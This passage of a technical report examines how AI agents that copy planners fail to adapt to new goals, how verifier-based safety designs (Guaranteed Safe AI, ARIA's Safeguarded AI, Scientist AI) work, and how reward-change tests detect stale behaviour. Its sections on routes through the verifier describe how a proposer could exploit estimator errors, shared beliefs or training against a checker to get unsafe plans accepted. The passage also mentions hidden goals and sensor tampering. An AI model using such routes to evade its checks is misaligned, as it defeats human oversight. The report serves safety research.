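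In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) reports the newest measurements, from an AlphaZero-style network trained in 2.5 days on a single machine with eight graphics cards. Its rating rose from 1,658 without search to 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first 100 simulations accounted for half of the total gain, so a designer who cannot run a full search may still gain a lot from a small one.

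Better networks have also raised the level of play without search. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a transformer on games in which Leela had searched 600 positions per move. When the network played the move its policy ranked highest, it reached a rating of 2,374, above the 2,299 of Ruoss and colleagues' best network, while using about 1/56 as much computation per move. It reached 2,466 when it instead evaluated the position after every legal move, which involves looking one move ahead using the true rules of chess.

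Miłosz and colleagues point out that imitating a search is not quite the right way to train a network to play without one. Visit counts are a noisy guide to which move a network should play if it cannot search on the next turn. The training games also come from a stronger player, so the network alone reaches positions that those games seldom contain. After Miłosz and colleagues trained Monroe and colleagues' network further by self-play without search, it found 81% of mates in four, up from 77%, but its overall strength hardly changed.

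A copy can also acquire preferences that the planner's goal does not include. Miłosz and colleagues describe research on a smaller network of the same type, which often computed a winning move in its middle layers and then replaced it with a safer one near the output. Suppressing this late bias restored most of the lost wins. A network without explicit search may still evaluate outcomes, since some networks do appear to plan internally. Monroe and colleagues cite evidence of this in a Leela transformer.

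### Planning in training or at decision time

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much each use of search contributes to MuZero's performance. During training, the search supplies targets for the policy and chooses the actions that generate experience. After training, it chooses the actions on which the agent is evaluated. The researchers switched these uses on and off across eight tasks, scoring an untrained policy as 0% and the full MuZero as 100%.

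| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step look-ahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both uses in training | 90.3% |
| Both uses in training, and after training | 100% |

A network trained with search but acting without it kept about nine tenths of the performance. Search after training made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. Even in training, trees only two steps deep worked reasonably well, including in Go. Giving trained agents far more simulations than usual, up to 625 per decision, lowered the median score by 4.7 percentage points in the tasks tested, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated.

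This is a strong argument for dropping the planner if the task will stay the same. It provides little evidence about what happens when the goal changes, because every agent was scored on the reward it had trained on. Hamrick and colleagues did vary the environment by moving agents to new mazes in a simplified Ms. Pac-Man. Search helped only slightly, even with a perfect simulator, and performance levelled off well below that of an agent trained on the new mazes. Keeping the planner therefore doesn't guarantee flexibility if it still depends on a prior and a value estimate from the old setting.

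### Giving the copy a new goal

Unlike a simple model-predictive controller, a network that has copied a planner has no utility input that an engineer could edit. Suppose it copied the ideal planner's choice in the two-door example. It learned to go left without having to learn the probability of coffee, the value of coffee or the scores of 0.80 and 0.45, and it still goes left after the swap.

Ruoss and colleagues' network keeps slightly more of the planner's flexibility because it rates every move. An engineer could make it play badly by choosing the lowest-rated move, but could not make it try to win while keeping its queen. For most new goals, someone has to run the planner under the new utility function and train another copy. That took 2.5 days for Braun's network and 40 days for the strongest AlphaGo Zero.

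The usual reply is to use a goal-conditioned policy A(s, g), which takes a description g of the current goal as an input and is trained on many goals. Dreamer 4's task input is one example, and LeCun's configurator likewise adjusts the policy module for each task. Such a policy can change its behaviour as soon as g changes, without retraining or search.

In the two-door example, suppose g contains the utilities of coffee and tea, and the policy is trained on many pairs of these values while the utility of the empty room stays at 0. The ideal planner goes right whenever tea is worth more than 0.89 times as much as coffee. A network can learn this boundary and will then respond correctly to the swap without predicting any outcome.

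But the policy has learned the boundary only for the kinds of goal it trained on. Suppose both drinks are worth 0.5. R scores 0.45 and L scores 0.40, so the policy goes right. If someone now values the empty room at 1, L scores 0.60 and R scores 0.55, so the planner switches to L. Training hasn't taught the policy to switch, even if g includes an entry for the empty room's value, because that value never varied in training. TD-MPC2's task codes have a similar limitation.

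A network can accept input settings that its training does not support. Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 predicts human chess moves and takes the players' ratings as inputs, on a scale from 0 to 5,000. It learned from human games, and the strongest people rate about 3,000. If an engineer sets the rating to 4,500, the network will still produce a move, but nothing in its training indicates how a player of that strength would move. A policy that takes a goal as input can fail in the same way when the goal is unlike those it was trained on.

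A policy that takes the goal as input still has the planner's old beliefs built in. The boundary of 0.89 depends on tea being behind door R with probability 0.9. If that probability falls to 0.5, the correct boundary becomes 1.6, but a policy whose observations don't reveal the change still uses 0.89. When coffee is worth 0.5 and tea 0.6, a planner with an updated world model goes left, because left scores 0.40 and right scores 0.30, while the policy still goes right.

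## Proposals that pair a world model with a verifier

Several proposals for safe AI use a separate component to predict what a policy's actions would bring about and block the bad ones, even if the policy acts without planning. A proposer produces a plan or a policy by any method, and a verifier uses a world model to check its consequences against a specification. The verifier therefore evaluates outcomes before every action, but it only has to accept or reject each proposal, which can leave most of the choice to the proposer.

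### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe the general form of these designs. It has three components:

- The world model gives, for each state and action, one or more probability distributions over what happens next. Several distributions can represent cases where nobody can justify a single probability, such as how a particular person will behave.
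- The safety specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every combination of a policy and a world model, for example the probability that the policy injures someone.
- The verifier calculates this number or puts a bound on it.

The system has a safety guarantee if the result falls in a permitted set, such as all probabilities of injury below one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and consider at least level 8 necessary for a strong guarantee. Ad hoc testing is at level 1. Level 9 requires a bound that the true probability cannot exceed if the world model is right, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read.

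The specification takes the place of the utility function. It applies to whatever the proposer submits, so unlike LeCun's built-in costs, it also constrains a policy that doesn't plan. Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that the system has no reason to keep optimising afterwards. A utility function without an upper limit always gives a planner a reason to look for something better.

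These proposals keep the world model separate from the policy partly because the world model may be easier to understand. The rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well, so people can check the rules even if they cannot interpret the policy.

### Safeguarded AI

The British research agency ARIA set out to build such a system. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original plan, called it a gatekeeper and proposed to build it from adapted copies of a frontier AI model:

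1. AI models help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification. Teams of people audit the mathematical model.
2. Further training turns a copy of the frontier model into a policy for the task.
3. Another copy searches for a proof that the policy meets the specification, and a small, formally verified program checks the proof.
4. During operation, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model. If the system can no longer verify the main policy, a backup policy takes over.

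The backup policy performs the task less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. One example specification limits the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

ARIA has since moved the £18 million set aside for a machine-learning team to tools for writing and checking proofs. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped selecting the team because he expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities without it. Nora Ammann then succeeded him as programme director. In her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she gives a further reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

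According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems such as electricity grids, and now prioritises cybersecurity. A call for teams to verify or attack security-critical components ran until 1 July 2026. The £59 million programme ends in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to certify the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, but a general-purpose gatekeeper is no longer the main goal.

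Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, whose verified software components withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. A world model for software is also much easier to write than one for a city or an economy.

### Bounding the probability of harm

When nobody can write down an exact world model, the verifier can consider many at once. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare these models, which they call theories, to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Each theory has a posterior, its probability given the data so far, and each predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Suppose there are four:

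| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1% |
| B | 0.25 | 2% |
| C | 0.04 | 30% |
| D | 0.01 | 90% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 3.3%, so a guardrail that blocks actions above 5% would allow this one. A more cautious guardrail uses the highest prediction among the plausible theories. It counts a theory as plausible if the theory's posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones. With α = 0.03, it keeps A, B and C and blocks the action, because C predicts a 30% probability of harm. With α = 0.1, it keeps only A and B and allows the action.

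Bengio and colleagues assume that the guardrail considers the true theory and gives it a prior probability above zero. They prove that if α is smaller than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the harm of any action.

One test of the guardrail used a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes when a payout is too high. The agent starts with 1,024 equally probable theories about the payouts, so a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail based on the average. With large values, it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 50%, even though it overestimated harm across all actions more often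 than the theorem requires.

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, the machine often exploded when the limit was 10% per action. A constant 10% risk per action compounds to 93% over the 25 actions of an episode.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI applies the same idea to a large neural network. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses this design, in which a predictor without goals of its own evaluates the actions another AI proposes and blocks any that seem too likely to cause harm. LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models.

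Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how to train the predictor to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed dataset. The dataset records most text as "someone claimed X" instead of "X", so the predictor has to explain what people write and has no incentive to imitate it. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it answers, a property they call consequence invariance.

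This design separates beliefs from utility more fully than any other in this report. MuZero learns its world model by predicting rewards, whereas this predictor's training uses no reward for outcomes. The designers express their preferences only in the guardrail, by describing a harmful event in ordinary language.

Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of the harmful event with and without the release. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the event's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold amount. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working but estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. If the chance of harm without the answer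 were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds by about 3.7.

Using log-odds makes the guardrail stricter about small risks than large ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it would block an answer that raised the probability of harm from 0.01% to 0.1%, because the log-odds would rise by 2.3. It would release an answer that raised the probability from 50% to 60%, because the log-odds would rise by only 0.4.

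Small increases in the log-odds of harm can also add up. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds by 0.05, none would come near the threshold, but together they would multiply the odds by about 148. Bengio and colleagues (2026) therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment. The rule for single answers does not ensure that this limit is met, so they assume that an ideal predictor behind the guardrail would stay within it.

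Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would exceed the limit despite the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

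The theorem follows from these definitions in a few lines, so the hard part is showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because no training signal favours such errors. These arguments are reasonable, but they do not measure either number. R would be especially hard to measure for accurate predictors, since random initialisation almost never produces one. The theorem also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor.

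### Language models with external checkers

For some tasks, good checkers already exist, and a language model can serve as the proposer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes the example of a model that translates a program from C to Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to do the same thing as the C program and to be free of certain security flaws. The world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do.

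*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) reports how well GPT-4 solved planning puzzles with the help of a verifier. GPT-4 proposed a plan, the program VAL checked it against an exact model of the puzzle, and GPT-4 tried again with a list of the errors. Within 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82% of problems about stacking blocks and 70% of problems about transporting packages. It solved only about 10% of the block problems when the objects and actions were renamed to disguise them.

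Every accepted plan was correct according to VAL's model, including those for the disguised problems. VAL could not help when GPT-4 never proposed a correct plan. On its own, GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary block problems. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of success, GPT-4 would have solved more than 99% of them within 15 attempts. Fewer were solved, so GPT-4 must have kept failing on particular problems.

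Current models make much better proposals than GPT-4. This makes the combination more useful, but the checker also rejects fewer proposals and has less influence on which plan the system carries out.

### How much a verifier selects

A verifier that accepts a fraction p of the proposer's plans supplies log₂(1/p) bits of selection, where each bit halves the possibilities. If it accepts 1%, it supplies log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits, and the proposer submits 100 plans on average for each one accepted. If it accepts 90%, it supplies only 0.15 bits.

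A system can also score n plans and take the best. Let u be a plan's rank among all the plans the proposer might submit, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. One random plan is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has the probability density n · uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between the two distributions measures the selection:

∫₀¹ n · uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n · uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64 this is 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 nats, or about 4.6 bits. Ties between plans would lower it.

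A long plan can contain far more selection than this. If a plan has 1,000 steps with 32 options each, choosing one particular plan takes 1,000 × log₂(32) = 5,000 bits.

| Choice | Bits of selection |
|---|---|
| Accept 90% of proposals | 0.15 |
| Accept 1% of proposals | 6.6 |
| Take the best of 64 | at most 4.6 |
| Accept 1%, then take the best of 64 accepted plans | at most 11.2 |
| Accept one proposal in a million | 19.9 |
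| Specify every step of the long plan | 5,000 |

The number of bits a verifier supplies does not measure how important its checks are. A verifier that supplies 6.6 bits might block every plan that would kill someone. The acceptance rate can also understate the influence of a strict specification. If only one in 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ random plans is acceptable, a good proposer will have learned to submit mostly acceptable plans. The verifier then rejects few of them, but the specification still accounts for 4,000 of the plan's 5,000 bits. The proposer chooses the remaining 1,000 bits, and nothing has scored the outcomes that depend on them.

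In the two-door example, suppose the specification limits the probability of injury and both doors are safe. A proposer with the old prior suggests door L 90% of the time, and the verifier accepts it every time. Swapping the values of coffee and tea doesn't change either behavior, because the specification mentions neither drink.

This arrangement fails the separation condition. If an accepted plan scores 1 and a rejected plan scores 0, the two doors have the same score, yet the action still reveals something about what the proposer has learned. Choosing at random among the accepted plans, as in the quantilizers covered in a later section, would not fully solve this, because the proposer also determines which plans are candidates.

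A designer could let an explicit utility function choose among the accepted plans. Choosing among 64 plans would add at most 4.6 bits. Adding 20 bits this way would require comparing about 2.9 million plans.

### Routes through the verifier

The proposer's beliefs can also influence the verifier's decision, most easily when the same AI writes the world model. Dalrymple's original plan used copies of one frontier model to help write the world model, search for proofs and act as the policy. If the frontier model wrongly believes that a chemical is harmless, the policy may release it, the world model may leave out the harm, and the proof that nobody gets hurt will still be valid. A proof checker cannot detect this error, because it checks only that the conclusion follows from the world model.

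Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two safeguards fail independently, each once in n cases, both fail only once in n² cases. Two independent reviewers who each miss 1% of hazards would both miss one in 10,000. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, both may miss the same 1%. This is why both versions of ARIA's programme rely on people to audit the models or the assumptions behind the proofs. However, the auditors also have to notice what a model leaves out.

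Unsafe plans could also get past the verifier when a neural network estimates the probability of harm. A proposer could find plans that the network misjudges, much as the adversary found Go positions that KataGo misjudged, and Bengio and colleagues (2024) list this among their open problems. This could happen even if the proposer isn't deliberately searching for errors. If the estimator wrongly accepts one unsafe plan in 10,000, and its errors are independent, a system that submits 10,000 different unsafe plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted.

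Training the proposer on the verifier's decisions makes this more likely, because it rewards plans that exploit the errors. A formal proof checker is much safer to train against. In the interview with ARIA, Dalrymple noted that a checker that demands a proof for all cases is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests. But the checker covers only the proof, so the AI can still exploit errors in the world model or the specification.

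Scientist AI also has a learned proposer, the Explainer, inside its predictor. For difficult questions, the Explainer suggests statements that might be relevant, and the predictor averages over a small sample of them. If the Explainer rarely suggests the one statement that reveals a danger, a small sample will usually miss it, even if the predictor would have evaluated it correctly. Sampled MuZero can miss a good action in the same way.

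Finally, a specification leaves most outcomes unconstrained. One for an electricity grid might limit the probability of a blackout but not prices or pollution. If many schedules meet that limit, the proposer's tendencies determine who pays and which power stations run. The verifier may have predicted all of these effects in detail, but only the probability of a blackout affects its decision.

### The permitted-set defence

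Defenders of these designs can accept that bypasses exist but argue that they do no harm if the verifier is sound. Dalrymple and colleagues take this position when they call their approach "agnostic" about how the AI was produced. If every accepted plan has a probability of harm of at most ε, so does any method of choosing among them, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. Even if the proposer follows an outdated prior, copies an old planner or has a hidden goal, it can only influence which accepted plan the system carries out.

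This is a strong argument, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the proposer. But the bound has to hold for every plan the proposer could submit, not just on average. Suppose there are a million possible plans, half of them unsafe, and the verifier accepts all the safe plans and one in 10,000 of the unsafe ones. It accepts 500,000 safe plans and 50 unsafe ones. A proposer whose choices are unrelated to the verifier's errors would cause harm about once in 10,000 accepted plans, but one that could recognise the 50 errors could cause harm every time.

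Picking out those 50 plans takes only log₂(500,050/50) ≈ 13.3 bits of selection, while a long plan contains 5,000 bits. The proposer's large amount of selection is therefore harmless if the bound always holds, but dangerous if it only usually does.

The 2024 theorem has the right form because it covers every action at once, but it assumes exact posteriors, which a neural network can only approximate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is therefore cautious about a guardrail for a separately built agent. It calls for more research into whether the guardrail would guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals. It also suggests that stronger guarantees would require constraints on the agent's design, in which case how the proposer works would matter after all.

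The defence also requires that nothing the proposer produces can affect the world without the verifier's approval, that the system carries out exactly the plan the verifier checked, and that someone limits the total risk across many plans. The backup controller needs its own guarantee, because a proposer can trigger it by submitting plans that fail verification.

Even if all these conditions hold, the defence guarantees only that a bypass cannot cause the specified harms more often than the bound allows. The system may still fail to pursue its users' current goals. For example, a grid controller that never causes a blackout may follow last year's priorities in everything else.

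### World models and specifications for open settings

The most common objection is that the world is too complicated for an adequate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies: a model can include its own uncertainty, any approach to safety depends on some assumptions about the world, and an AI that can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well.

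The first reply is correct, but it can lead to a weak guarantee or rule out useful plans. In their example, if the model's probability of being wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that guaranteed probability is only about 37%. They also suggest that the model allow for every way a person might plausibly behave, instead of trying to predict behaviour. The verifier may then have to reject many useful plans because somebody could respond to them badly, much as the cautious guardrail rejected almost every arm of the gambling machine.

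The third reply is weaker than it looks. To carry out a dangerous plan, an AI needs good predictions only for the situations the plan passes through, and it can correct course on the way, whereas a verifier needs valid bounds for every plan it accepts. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot audit.

Specifications raise a similar problem because harm is vague, and a measurable substitute may no longer match real harm once a powerful system optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal goal or specification, that AI can help people find gaps in a draft, and that some narrow specifications are already practical, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Bengio and colleagues (2026) concede that defining harm well enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the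 alignment problem by itself, but reply that their definition can be imperfect because training never optimises the predictor against it. This protects the predictor, but a separate agent that proposes actions to the guardrail may still be under pressure to find gaps in the definition.

Bengio and colleagues (2024) compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data will not favour the right one. The cautious guardrail probably keeps both theories if α is small enough. If it does, and the right theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, whereas one that used only the most probable theory might not.

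AI progress has most weakened the objection that proofs take too much work. Formal verification used to require highly specialised work even for fairly simple programs, and the effort grew quickly with a program's size. An AI can now do much of the search for a proof, and a checker of a few hundred lines confirms the result, so people do not have to trust the AI or understand the proof. Ammann expects that people will instead mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, and part of ARIA's programme now develops ways for people to examine these for hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

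## Tests that reveal a bypass by changing the reward

A system can satisfy its verifier and still pursue an old goal, like the grid controller that follows last year's priorities. The most direct way to detect this is to change the value of outcomes and see whether the system's behaviour changes. Psychologists have run such tests on animals since the 1980s, and computer scientists have adapted them for planners that learn.

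### Outcome devaluation in animals

An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the food worthless to the rat while it is away from the lever. According to the review *Place vs. Response Learning*, experimenters most often do this by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. The experimenter then returns the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers food. Psychologists call the rat's behaviour goal-directed if it presses less than it otherwise would, and a habit if it keeps pressing.

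The test depends on withholding the food. If pressing still produced it, a rat that had stored only the value of pressing would soon learn that pressing had become unpleasant, and would stop too. Without the food, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now bad. Swapping the values of coffee and tea in the two-door example tests a machine in the same way.

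A gentler way to lower a reward's value is to let the animal have its fill of it before the test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a nutritional drink. Before one test they had 45 minutes to drink that flavour, and before another they had the same time to drink one the lever had never produced. After limited training, they pressed significantly less when they had just drunk the flavour the lever produced. Fullness cannot explain the difference, because the mice drank similar amounts before both tests.

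Extended practice can turn actions into habits, as *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes, but animals with too little practice can also keep responding after the reward is devalued. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats with 16 training sessions pressed a lever less after devaluation and rats with 31 sessions did not, which is the usual pattern. Rats with only two or eight sessions also kept pressing. When the researchers added an unfamiliar lever, the rats with more training preferred the familiar one, while the briefly trained rats seem to have treated the two alike, perhaps because they had not yet learned what their own lever produced. An animal can therefore fail the devaluation test because a habit bypasses its knowledge of outcomes, or because it lacks that knowledge.

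### Local Change Adaptation

Van Seijen and colleagues designed a similar test for reinforcement learning agents, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two exits on opposite sides, T1 and T2, and the test has three phases:

1. The agent trains across the whole environment until it stops improving. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode close to T1, behind a one-way passage, so it sees nothing else.
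3. The agent trains across the whole environment again. At regular intervals, the experimenter pauses training, starts the agent about halfway between the exits and records how often it reaches T2 in time.

In a simple grid world with two exits, T1 and T2, van Seijen and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.97, so a delay of 23 steps halves a reward. At first, the agent should go to T1 unless T2 is at least 23 steps closer. After the reward at one exit changes, it should go to T2 unless T1 is at least 23 steps closer. The grid is only 25 squares long, so this change reverses the best direction almost everywhere. An ideal planner computes the new best directions while it is still confined to the area around T1, and heads for T2 from the start of the third phase.

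The agent's score is its regret:

regret = Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ

where fᵢ is the share of runs in the i-th evaluation that reach T2 in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that never reaches T2 during its first 10,000 steps and always does afterwards has a regret of 10,000. The table gives regrets in thousands, and the "from scratch" column is for agents that learned the new task without the first two phases.

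| Method | From scratch | After the local change | After the local change, learning rate cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model, full value iteration | 7.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Learned model, one value update per step | 10.25 | 1.72 | 1.87 |
| Sarsa, no model | 30.09 | 14.92 | 134.82 |

An agent that uses full value iteration recomputes the value of every state from its model before each action. It has no regret even if it learns the model slowly, because it has as much time as it needs before the evaluations begin. Sarsa learns the values of actions directly from experience, so it has to revisit states to correct them. The agent with one update per step also has an accurate model, but it recomputes only the value of the state it is in. In other states, its stored values still lead to T1 until it visits those states and updates them.

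Van Seijen and colleagues also varied how far ahead the model predicts from a single action. Models that predict 1, 2 and 5 steps ahead had regrets of 1.68, 24.87 and 34.77 thousand. The two-step and five-step models did worse than Sarsa because their predictions include the agent's old behaviour, as in the kitchen example. When the agents learned the new task from scratch, the order was reversed, with regrets of 42.98, 40.25 and 34.51. Measuring only how fast an agent learns one task would therefore favour the five-step model, even though it adapted worst.

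### MuZero on Mountain Car

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on their version of Mountain Car, where T1 is at the top of the hill and T2 is at rest at the bottom. PlaNet has no score because it failed to solve this task, probably due to the task's long horizon. They varied the share of root noise in the policy prior and the number of steps MuZero's model predicts ahead during training. The regrets are again in thousands, but not comparable with those from the grid.

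| Root noise | Trained on 3 steps | Trained on 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.93 | 6.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 2.46 |
| 0.4 | 4.35 | 4.66 |

Sarsa's regret was 7.30 and MuZero's was 2.24 at best, while an ideal planner would have none. With a noise of 0.1, MuZero was only slightly better than Sarsa, and at 0.6 or above it no longer learned the right policy.

We would expect the improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 if the old prior was keeping the search on the route to T1. But noise also changes the experience that MuZero trains on, so the result does not isolate the prior's effect. Doubling the search from 50 to 100 simulations made little difference, but this is only weak evidence against the prior being the cause. Under AlphaZero's search formula with three actions, the doubling reduces the prior's weight by only about 27%.

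Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that MuZero adapts poorly because parts of it depend on the policy it followed in training, but they leave the cause open. Wan and colleagues believe stale values are partly responsible. MuZero computes new value targets only for states it visits, so it computes none for the rest of the environment while it is confined to the area around T1.

### PlaNet and DreamerV2

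Wan and colleagues argue that a regret above zero is weak evidence about whether an agent plans, because an agent that can explore the whole environment again can relearn the task without using its model. In their version of LoCA, they evaluate the agent during the second phase, while it is still training only near T1. Evaluations can start anywhere in the environment, and an agent counts as adaptive if its average reward comes close to the best possible in both the first and second phases.

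An agent can earn a higher average reward than another without adapting to a changed reward. Wan and colleagues compared three agents with learned models in a grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted when the reward changed. It used a one-step model and updated the values of randomly chosen states. The other two mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. Sarsa scored higher than those two because it kept heading for T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1.

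They then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, an earlier Dreamer agent, on a simulated arm with two joints. The agents saw the arm only through small images and earned reward by holding its tip on either of two targets in opposite corners. Both learned the original task, but neither adapted when the reward at target T1 fell.

After the reward changes, an agent's replay buffer, its store of past experience, still contains many records of the old reward. Wan and colleagues therefore also tried emptying the buffer at the start of each phase and refilling it with 50 episodes of random behaviour. The agents still failed, even though this is more help than an agent would normally get, since someone has to tell it when the task has changed.

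Maps of DreamerV2's predicted rewards show why. With the old buffer, its reward model kept overestimating the reward at T1. With the fresh buffer, it predicted the reward at T1 correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the environment were completely wrong because it had no training data from there.

### Four failures and a second measurement

From these experiments, Wan and colleagues identify four reasons why an agent with a learned model may fail to adapt:

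- Stale values: the agent relies on a value function and updates it only for the states it is visiting.
- Policy-conditioned predictions: the model's predictions assume that the agent will keep behaving as it did in training.
- Interference: a large replay buffer keeps teaching the model the old reward.
- Forgetting: with a small buffer, a neural network loses its predictions for places the agent has not visited recently.

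Only stale values and policy-conditioned predictions are bypasses. An agent with stale values may know that T1 now gives a reward of 1 and still go there, because it uses a value it computed earlier instead of a prediction. An agent with a policy-conditioned model treats its own later choices as facts about the world, so it never scores the alternatives.

Interference and forgetting give the agent false beliefs. If its model predicts that T1 still gives more reward than T2, an ideal planner using that model would also go to T1. These failures involve reward only because LoCA requires the agent to learn the reward from experience. PETS would not have to learn it, because an engineer supplies its reward function, but its model of the environment's dynamics could still be wrong.

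All four failures can keep an agent away from T2, so a reward-change test must also measure what the model predicts. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, 2023) measured this for DreamerV2 at the end of the second phase. With a large replay buffer, the model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1. With a small one, it predicted about 1 at T1 but had forgotten the reward at T2. The table combines these measurements with the results expected from the two bypasses.

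| Failure | Predicted reward at T1 | Predicted reward at T2 | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale values | 1 | 2 | Bypass |
| Policy-conditioned predictions | 1 | 2 | Bypass |
| Interference | About 2.5 | 2 | False belief |
| Forgetting | 1 | Lost | False belief |

To use the measurement, an experimenter would compare what the agent does with what an ideal planner would do given the agent's own predictions. If both go to T1, the agent has a false belief. If the ideal planner would go to T2 and the agent doesn't, the agent either has a bypass or searches too little to find the route. Predicted rewards at the exits cannot distinguish the two bypasses, so the experimenter would also have to get the model's predictions for action sequences the old policy would not have taken.

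These predictions are easy to obtain from an agent with an explicit model. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) compares DreamerV3's predictions with what happens when the simulation changes abruptly. In a task where an arm carries a ball, a local change more than doubled the error in the predicted observations and sharply raised the error in the predicted reward. Predictions for some parts of the arm, such as the wrist's rotation, hardly changed. Only the simulation changed, not the goal, but the same monitoring could show which predictions are out of date after a change of reward.

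For agents without an explicit model, *General agents contain world models* (2025) recovers beliefs from behaviour by estimating the probabilities of moving between states from an agent's choices under many goals. The estimates stay accurate even if the agent fails badly at some goals, as long as it does well on average at goals that take many steps. Using this procedure to explain a failed reward-change test risks being circular, because it infers beliefs from competent behaviour and the agent has just behaved incompetently. An experimenter could reduce this risk by recovering the model from goals the agent handles well, then checking whether that model would have been enough for the new goal.

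### Repairing the model's beliefs

Wan and colleagues built an adaptive agent that uses a linear model instead of neural networks. Each state activates only a few of the model's features, so learning about T1 hardly affects predictions elsewhere. The agent also avoids stale values by updating the values of states drawn from a store of recently visited states. A version with neural networks failed because of interference and forgetting.

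Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues solved this problem by changing which experiences the agent discards. When a new experience arrives and its neighbourhood is full, their buffer removes the oldest experience in that neighbourhood instead of the oldest overall. New experience near T1 therefore replaces old experience near T1 without removing the records of T2. A network trained on early random behaviour determines which states are neighbours by giving similar representations to states one action apart.

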